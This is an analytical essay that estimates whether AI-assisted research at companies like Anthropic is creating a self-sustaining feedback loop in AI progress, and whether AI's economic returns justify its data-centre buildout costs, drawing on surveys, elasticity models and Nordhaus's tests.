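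Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models to suggest an alternative. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. These figures show that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

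Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. This is plausible, but it makes checking the work the bottleneck. If Claude writes code faster than people can review it, as Anthropic expects, the extra code will have to wait or be merged with less scrutiny. Anthropic has responded by having Claude review code too, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

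### Why staff estimates of uplift are weak evidence

Uplift is how much more research or engineering people get done with AI than without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate theirs, and their median estimate with Mythos Preview was about fourfold. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

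People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with it. They had overestimated their speed with AI by about half. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may not have become better at estimating.

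A second difficulty is that people do different work when they have AI. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting it as four years of output exaggerates its value. In a survey, METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. It still regards such surveys as flawed, mainly because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions.

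Even an accurate estimate of how much individuals speed up would not show how much the whole company does. An engineer who codes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a true fourfold speedup of labour would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Its low-confidence guess is that the true speedup of labour was nearer 1.55-fold.

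METR called the informal polls that produced the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed the questions. A rise from sixfold to twelvefold within a few months could still be informative if people exaggerate by the same factor each time. But the comparison may get harder as staff forget what working without AI was like.

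### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues turn such figures into an estimate of the loop's strength. They multiply three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Because the ECI is already a logarithmic scale, one can write the product in ECI points:

loop strength = r × e × c

Here r is the return to research, and e is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one ECI point. The number of ECI points that models gain when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm) is c. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

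Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They set c at 6.5, the slope they get from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. They assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as many points, which may not hold for methods that work better at larger scale.

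With these values, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The increase so far seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering. If the staff's fourfold estimate is right, and uplift grew by the same percentage with each of the 16 points, it grew by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. The table repeats the calculation with the lower estimates of uplift.

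| Assumed uplift over 16 points | Extra research effort per point | Loop strength if r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold (Redwood Research's guess) | 2.8% | 0.18 |
| 2-fold (Kwa's minimum) | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold (median of Anthropic's staff) | 9.1% | 0.56 |

Even the last row is below the threshold, and it is probably an overestimate. It applies the uplift in people's own work to all research, although much of research consists of experiments on expensive chips. The figures are also only loosely comparable, because staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

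But the threshold depends on r. Tadepalli collects estimates of r ranging from 0.83 for the Stockfish chess program to 1.89 for language models. Each point has to add about 19% to research effort if r is 0.83, but only about 8% if r is 1.89, in which case a true fourfold uplift would already be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate e, using company budgets. Data from 2023 imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running roughly 15–30% more copies of a model. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, a point adds 1.5–3% to its research effort. For a point to add 15%, the company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on them. Outsiders have almost no data on what the companies spend.

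The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the entire fourfold uplift came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The October poll at Anthropic, which came after the paper, points in the same direction. If uplift doubled from sixfold to twelvefold, the gain per point would be above the threshold if the newer model was less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. With a 10-point lead, the gain would be about 7% per point, which is below the threshold. The same doubts about staff estimates apply to this calculation.

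### Why a doubled pace could still fade

METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled may seem to show that the loop has passed the threshold. It doesn't, because a weaker loop can also double the pace. From the same model one can work out what happens once progress has settled at a steady rate:

growth = growth without AI's help / (1 − loop strength)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace of progress as long as people keep adding researchers and chips. This is close to the 0.56 in the table. The agreement may be a coincidence, because one year is too short to know whether Anthropic's progress has settled.

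If the outside inputs stopped growing, a loop of this strength could not sustain the pace of progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when the inputs stop growing, and λ and β in the research equation both equal 1. After one year, efficiency would be growing about twofold a year, and after three years, about 1.5-fold a year.

The inputs to AI research were all growing fast. According to estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The compute companies use to run AI systems as researchers grew faster still. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again if it is now above 1%.

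METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speedup, but companies can also get more research by spending more to run more agents. Part of the benefit METR credits to AI may come from this spending and not from better models. A company would have to hold its spending on agents fixed to separate the two.

The speedup could also come from a single change in working habits. Suppose research effort triples every year, λ and β are both 1, and the switch to AI agents doubles effort once on top of that growth. Efficiency at first improves twice as fast as before, but a year later only about 20% faster, because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner.

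Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI is less than a year away from fully automating its own development. That may prove right, but even full automation would sustain an acceleration by itself only if r were above 1.

### More agents, fewer new ideas

Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense as Cunningham and colleagues, the loop's current strength is 0.1 to 0.2, close to the value implied by Redwood Research's guess about uplift. By the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain, the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how far one trusts staff estimates of their own productivity.

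In October, Naam made the related point that running more agents in parallel has diminishing returns, which means λ is below 1 in the research equation. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred times as many agents produce only ten times the improvement. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the previous one.

Cunningham and a colleague, Manish Shetty, compare AI research to picking apples. Suppose a tree has 1,000 apples and an AI model is tall enough to reach 300. A hundred agents will pick those 300 faster than ten will, but neither group can pick more. A taller model that can reach 400 adds 100 apples, which enough agents will also pick quickly. If this is a good description, progress depends on how much higher each new model reaches, and extra agents soon add very little. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents gained less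 and less from larger budgets, which fits the description.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Suppose training consists of two kinds of computation, each taking half the chips' time, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even unlimited improvements to it could no more than double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the other part.

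Compute for experiments could be the tightest limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, a company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same chips will mostly have more ideas waiting to be tested. How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experiments, for example by predicting their results or designing smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if the two inputs can only be used in fixed proportions and rises as it becomes easier to replace one with the other. The table shows how much research output would grow if labour rose and the compute for experiments stayed the same, assuming that the two start out equally important.

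| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.5 | 4.6 | 320 |

Below an elasticity of 1, even unlimited labour runs into a ceiling, which is twofold in the second row. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic calculation suggested that companies can easily replace compute with labour. When they accounted for the fact that the experiments that matter grow with the leading models, they found that labour and compute are complements. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which is fair because the two versions lead to opposite forecasts.

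METR did not find a shortage of experimental compute at Anthropic, which is some evidence against a low ceiling, but only for the next 12 months and with low confidence. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so its experience can't show what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

### Loops that add up

One answer to these objections is that the software loop doesn't have to sustain the acceleration alone. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues developed a general model of feedback between several kinds of research and the wider economy in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more training compute, more data, and more chips to run both experiments and AI researchers. Acceleration can sustain itself if the strengths of all these loops add up to more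 than 1.

Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the loop through training compute and data 0.3, and the loop through research chips 0.2. Each would fade by itself, but together they add up to 1.06, which is enough for progress to accelerate. Only the first figure has any basis in data, but the example shows why a weak software loop does not rule out acceleration, and why a shortage of chips for experiments might delay progress without ending it.

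The feedback loops that run through money are much slower because factories, power stations and data centres take time to build. For now, these loops also depend on investors, because AI companies fund much of their research with outside capital rather than revenue from their models.

Tadepalli answers the apple-picking objection more directly by rejecting the standard research equation's assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of compute.

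An intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to take on new research tasks. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If it takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, a company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

The tasks left to people can limit research output even when AI does most of the work. In Tadepalli's main calibration, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. These limits assume that doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. If it can't, they fall to twofold and tenfold.

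Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes on new tasks by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. On these figures, better software alone would cut the share of work that needs people by more than two-thirds every year.

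He then calculates a return to research for each kind of progress, and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. He gets 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.6 to 8.2) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.5). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and only efficiency fell short in another 37%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from past data.

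The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The high return for capability also assumes that AI takes over real research tasks as quickly as it masters METR's cleaner ones. OpenAI's records of its own research tasks are some reason to doubt this.

Tadepalli's estimate of the return on efficiency may be too high as well. He measures the growth of research effort by staff numbers alone, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. If total effort instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, his estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. His model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

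Even a loop that passed the threshold might speed up only some abilities. The loop depends on AI that is good at improving AI, and much of that work involves problems with a clear score, such as making code run faster or lowering a model's loss. Cunningham and colleagues consider a near-term acceleration in such narrow abilities more likely than a general one. Models could then improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, but much more slowly at jobs where success is hard to measure.

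## What AI costs and what the economy gets back

If AI improves fastest at programming and mathematics, the rest of the economy may gain little. Tainter's test compares the benefit to a whole society with everything the society spends to get it. For AI, the costs include chips, buildings, electricity and borrowed money. The benefits are what customers pay for, what users gain beyond the price, and any rise in what people produce.

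### The cost of the buildout

The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and on computers and communications equipment. That is about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached.

Most of the money for the AI buildout comes from a few companies. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made capital investments of over $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they had spent in 2020. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. If developers complete the projects he counts, US investment in the buildout from 2025 to 2032 will total about $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than Americans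 spent on canals, railways or highways during the booms in each.

A data centre lasts for years, so a fair comparison is between its yearly cost and its yearly benefit. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, everything else lasts 20, and investors need a return of 8% a year, each dollar invested costs about 20 cents a year, or about $8.2 billion for the whole campus. Electricity at $70 a megawatt-hour adds about $0.6 billion a year, 7% of the total.

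Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost, even though it may limit how much companies can build. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), and the International Energy Agency expects about 950 by 2030, which is growth of 14% a year. The 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects in the United States by 2032 would use roughly as much electricity as all American homes do now.

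Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they rely more on outside money. Much of the new debt does not appear on their books. For example, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which Meta rents. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a company can report little debt even if the data centres it depends on are heavily indebted.

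### What customers pay and what users gain

Jared Bernstein, President Biden's former chief economist, puts the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. The industry has invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans about $6 trillion through 2030. Bernstein thinks it needs revenue of $2–3 trillion to justify this investment.

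At 20 cents a year per dollar spent, the $1 trillion already spent costs about $200 billion a year. Current revenue covers that and leaves about $100 billion for electricity, staff and research. The planned $6 trillion would cost $1.2 trillion a year before any of those expenses. Closing most of the gap Bernstein describes therefore depends on future customers. Revenue would have to grow about 61% a year to reach $2 trillion in four years. In *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (CBS News, 2026), an economist at Capital Economics says that even $2 trillion by the early 2030s seems very unlikely.

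Recent growth has been much faster than 61%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion by August 2026. Capital spending by the five big companies only doubled in 2026, so AI developers' revenue has been catching up with investment. But that revenue started from a very small base, and Todd doubts that Anthropic can sustain its early 2026 pace because there are not enough chips.

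Revenue also leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, which economists call consumer surplus. They often estimate it by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a month. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year in early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The increase equals about 0.2% of GDP, but it isn't counted in official output figures because most of these tools are free or nearly free. The amount is too large to ignore, even though answers to hypothetical questions are imprecise.

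### Why building data centres is not a return

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the boom has changed US output. By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The total was about 0.6% after including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices.

The effect is small because Americans import about 75% of what goes into the buildout, and GDP counts only domestic production. Earlier estimates often ignored these imports. Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, US GDP would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025, Lichtenberg reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025). Economists at Goldman Sachs later concluded that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, according to The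 Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026).

Furman's simulation measures the effect of the spending and leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. Its result would be the same if the finished data centres stood idle, so even the 0.3% is not a benefit of AI in Tainter's sense.

The boom may also have displaced other investment. The US economy was already near full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates and makes other projects more expensive. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on factory construction fell 22% in a year. AI is not the only possible cause, but any projects it crowded out count as part of its cost.

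### What companies report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on productivity across many companies, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies had adopted AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. A 1.4% productivity gain across the US economy would be worth about $470 billion a year. That would pay the yearly cost of roughly $2.3 trillion of data centres, well short of the $6 trillion planned. However, customers in other countries will also benefit from these data centres.

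The survey is already dated because it predates 2026's big improvements in AI agents. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years, is just as sceptical. In its November 2026 report, the panel concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). It found no economic effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

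That judgement is fair for investors as a group, but those two measures miss most of the value of free tools, as well as small gains. Quartz reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) at only 0.01 percentage points. Furman sees signs of a larger effect but calls them debatable. Productivity growth often varies by a percentage point from one year to the next, so even an effect 20 times as large as Penn Wharton's estimate would be hard to detect.

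### How computing could speed up the whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what economic data should look like if computing were about to transform growth. He points out that rapid progress in computing need not speed up the economy, because people also need food, energy and other goods that computers cannot replace. The outcome depends on how easily information can substitute for other goods.

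In his main model, companies produce goods with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Output then grows according to:

growth of output = s × (growth in capital's quality + growth in its quantity) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

Suppose capital's quality improves 10% a year, its quantity grows 5% a year and labour does not grow. Output then grows 1.5% a year if capital's share of income is 10%, and 12% a year if the share is 80%. So growth accelerates if capital's share rises.

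Whether s rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table shows how a share that starts at 10% changes when each worker has far more information capital, counting both quantity and quality.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share after a 1,000-fold increase | Share after a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
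| 0.8 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 31% | 64% |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, computing becomes so cheap that its share of income shrinks, and scarce labour limits growth. If it is above 1, companies keep moving work to computers, which raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computers, so growth keeps accelerating. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and quality improving 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

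Nordhaus also describes how consumer demand could speed up economic growth. As computing gets cheaper, people might buy so much more of it that they spend a growing share of their income on it. Growth in total consumption would then approach the rapid growth of the computing sector.

### Nordhaus's tests, then and now

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side, and applied them to US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the six. The last column gives its ratings from July 2026.

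| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's finding in 2015 | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper | No | Not rated |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it had drifted down since 1949 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | No, the yearly fall slowed from 1.5% to 0.5% | Not rated |
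| Capital grows much faster than output | No, it grew more slowly | Dropped |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wages grow ever faster | No, growth slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% a year | Not rated |

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests failed. He extended the trends in the two that passed, and in both cases growth would not exceed 20% a year for about a century or more.

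The two passes have held up since, but they provide little evidence about AI. Stanford's researchers fit a statistical model to each series using data up to 2019, then simulate what would have happened if any trend had stopped in 2010. They call the evidence strong if the latest figure is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. A trend that began long before modern AI can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing. This happened with capital's share of income, and with the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets.

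The rise in capital's share is also disputed. Official figures for labour's share do not remove customs duties, which have surged and go to the government rather than to workers or owners of capital. After removing these duties, Haver Analytics found no fall in labour's share in the three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

The Stanford lab dropped the test of capital against output because the ratio could rise or fall during an explosion. The value of capital could fall relative to output if better machines produce much more per dollar of equipment. Nordhaus expected a rise because he counted improvements in quality as more capital.

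The lab's new indicators are mixed too. Real interest rates are somewhat high, which is what we would see if people expected to be much richer and felt less need to save, but government borrowing can also raise them. Growth in electricity generation has ticked up slightly. A more demanding indicator is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. That share would reach 100% if machines could build more machines without any human labour, but it is flat or falling slightly.

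All these tests are better at confirming an acceleration than at predicting one. Nordhaus assumed a constant elasticity of substitution, but an AI system that learns a new kind of work raises that elasticity. The capital stock and the distribution of income change slowly, so they could look normal for years afterward.

### Diminishing returns or a delay

In his 2024 book, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil called slow productivity growth in the internet era a great economic mystery.

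One explanation, based on Tainter's theory, is that companies adopted the most valuable uses of computing first and now spend more for smaller gains. The usual alternative is that companies have not yet reorganised to take advantage of the new technology. Electricity is the standard example. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in factories. Many owners replaced a central steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged factories around the flow of work.

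Reorganisation can reduce measured productivity at first. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the same 100 people later produce 115 units a year with the new system, the redesign was a good investment, but the accounts recorded it only as a cost.

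In a survey of 734 US executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of a delay. They attribute the weak measured gains to extra revenue that has yet to arrive. But most companies use AI in a limited way, mainly by buying subscriptions, and the typical company has invested little in new equipment. This could shorten the delay, since companies don't have to rebuild their facilities to use these tools. It could also mean that few companies have begun the reorganisation that would bring the larger gains.

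Even if AI speeds up productivity growth after a delay, the speedup may not last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while people were adopting them, from two kinds with longer-lasting effects. The dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. Computers have so far looked more like the light bulb. US productivity growth rose in the late 1990s, decades after companies began buying computers, but fell back from the mid-2000s.

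If the gains from AI are delayed, companies that adopted it early and reorganised should pull ahead of similar companies over the next two or three years, even if they keep using the same models. Productivity growth should rise by nearly half a percentage point a year if the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey are right, and AI revenue should keep growing faster than investment. If returns are diminishing, the early adopters' gains should level off, companies should pay for more AI without producing much more, and AI revenue should start growing more slowly than investment.

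The rapid rise in AI revenue currently favours the view that productivity gains are delayed rather than absent, since customers rarely increase their spending this quickly on something useless. But some customers are experimenting, and others buy AI only because their competitors have it. The executives' forecasts are weaker evidence, because people who have just bought a technology tend to expect it to pay off. If productivity has still not risen by about 2029, delay will be a much less convincing explanation.

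### What a financial bust would test

Investors may lose patience before then. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall even as the technology improves. Furman points out in Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026) that customers can easily switch between Claude and ChatGPT, so perhaps no company will be able to dominate the market as Google did in search. Competition would then pass most of the benefit to users through lower prices. Society could get a high return on AI while investors got a poor one, as happened with many nineteenth-century railways.

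A credit squeeze is also a poor test of the technology. Lenders may withdraw because interest rates rise or because they cannot tell who owes what, and neither changes how much a model improves with ten times the compute. For the same reason, high share prices are not evidence that technical returns are high.

Furman estimates that an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of the stock market gains would take about half a percentage point off US growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Bernstein worries that hidden debts and circular deals, in which suppliers finance their own customers, could make the damage worse. Society would also keep less of lasting value than it did after the railway busts, because AI chips become obsolete within a few years.

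A bust would slow AI progress by cutting the money for chips and experiments. If chip performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, companies would have to cut their chip spending by about a third in a year before they bought less computing power than the year before. A slowdown after such a cut would not show that returns had diminished, because progress slows when investment falls even if returns are constant. But if AI kept improving as fast as before on much smaller budgets, that would be strong evidence that it had begun to sustain its own progress.

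## Whether AI makes problems cheaper to solve or adds new ones

Revenue and output figures show whether AI earns back its own cost, but Tainter's argument is about the cost of solving problems, which he expects to rise as a society grows more complex. AI could lower that cost by doing work that now takes teams of highly trained specialists. The saving shrinks if people have to spend more on maintaining AI systems, checking their work, and defending themselves against other people's use of them.

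### The burden of knowledge

One reason research gets more expensive is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who proposed the research equation) describes two ways they can respond. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

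Jones found both responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between patents. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example of narrow expertise. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn the design into a working chip, and he was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

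The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* accepts that something is getting harder but doubts that the harder part is finding ideas. Badly run scientific institutions, or obstacles between an idea and a finished product, could have the same effect. Jones has some evidence against this, since teams grew in all 36 of his technology categories and patents that build on a larger body of earlier patents tend to have more inventors.

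In Jones's model, the burden of learning slows growth in much the same way as running out of easy ideas, so either could explain a positive β in the research equation. But a shortage of easy ideas would slow any researcher, human or machine, while the burden of learning falls on people, who each have to start from nothing. Developers can train a model once and then run thousands of copies with the same knowledge. A model trained in many fields could also replace some of the specialists a team would otherwise need.

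Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist system for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight, the system went through more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. The one it kept was an approach her laboratory had never considered. But Pertl and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the protein clusters they wanted to target for the drug. When she later added the time and budget limits of a doctorate, it found no workable hypothesis.

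Pertl needed far less time to search the literature, but she still needed expert knowledge to notice the mistake. Students may get less practice acquiring such knowledge if AI does their routine work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with people learning to program. Those who asked a model for solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. AI can therefore ease the burden of knowledge or leave people less able to acquire the knowledge they need, depending on how they use it.

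### Results that a computer can check

The clearest examples of AI making problems easier to solve are in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, which allows for a smooth outside force on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that OpenAI later published solutions to more than 300 open questions in a single day.

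In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid.

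The 88 hours measure elapsed time, not effort. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years. Human work may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even so, mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades without solving it.

Software verification now takes much less expert labor too. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof covers everything the code is meant to do, while many of the new proofs cover narrower properties, such as never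 crashing with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size.

Both kinds of work produce answers that a computer can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so developers can let agents make thousands of attempts and throw away the failures. Automatic checking also lets developers use such problems for reinforcement learning. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. A famous conjecture may take only a few lines to state formally, but for a large program somebody has to define what "secure" means.

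### When AI speeds up only half the work

Suppose a result costs $100,000 to produce and check, and AI cuts the production cost by 90% but leaves the checking cost unchanged. The total saving depends on how much of the original $100,000 went to production.

| Cost of producing | Cost of checking | Total with AI | Saving | Saving if producing were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 | 81% | 90% |
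| $50,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | 45% | 50% |
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $91,000 | 9% | 10% |

When producing and checking cost the same, even free production would save only another $5,000.

The example assumes that AI's results are correct as often as people's. Suppose half of people's results in the middle row passed the check, so each correct result cost $200,000. If only a quarter of AI's results pass, each correct result costs $220,000, and AI has made the problem more expensive to solve. AI breaks even at a success rate of 27.5%. Where a computer does the checking for almost nothing, a far lower success rate would still be worthwhile.

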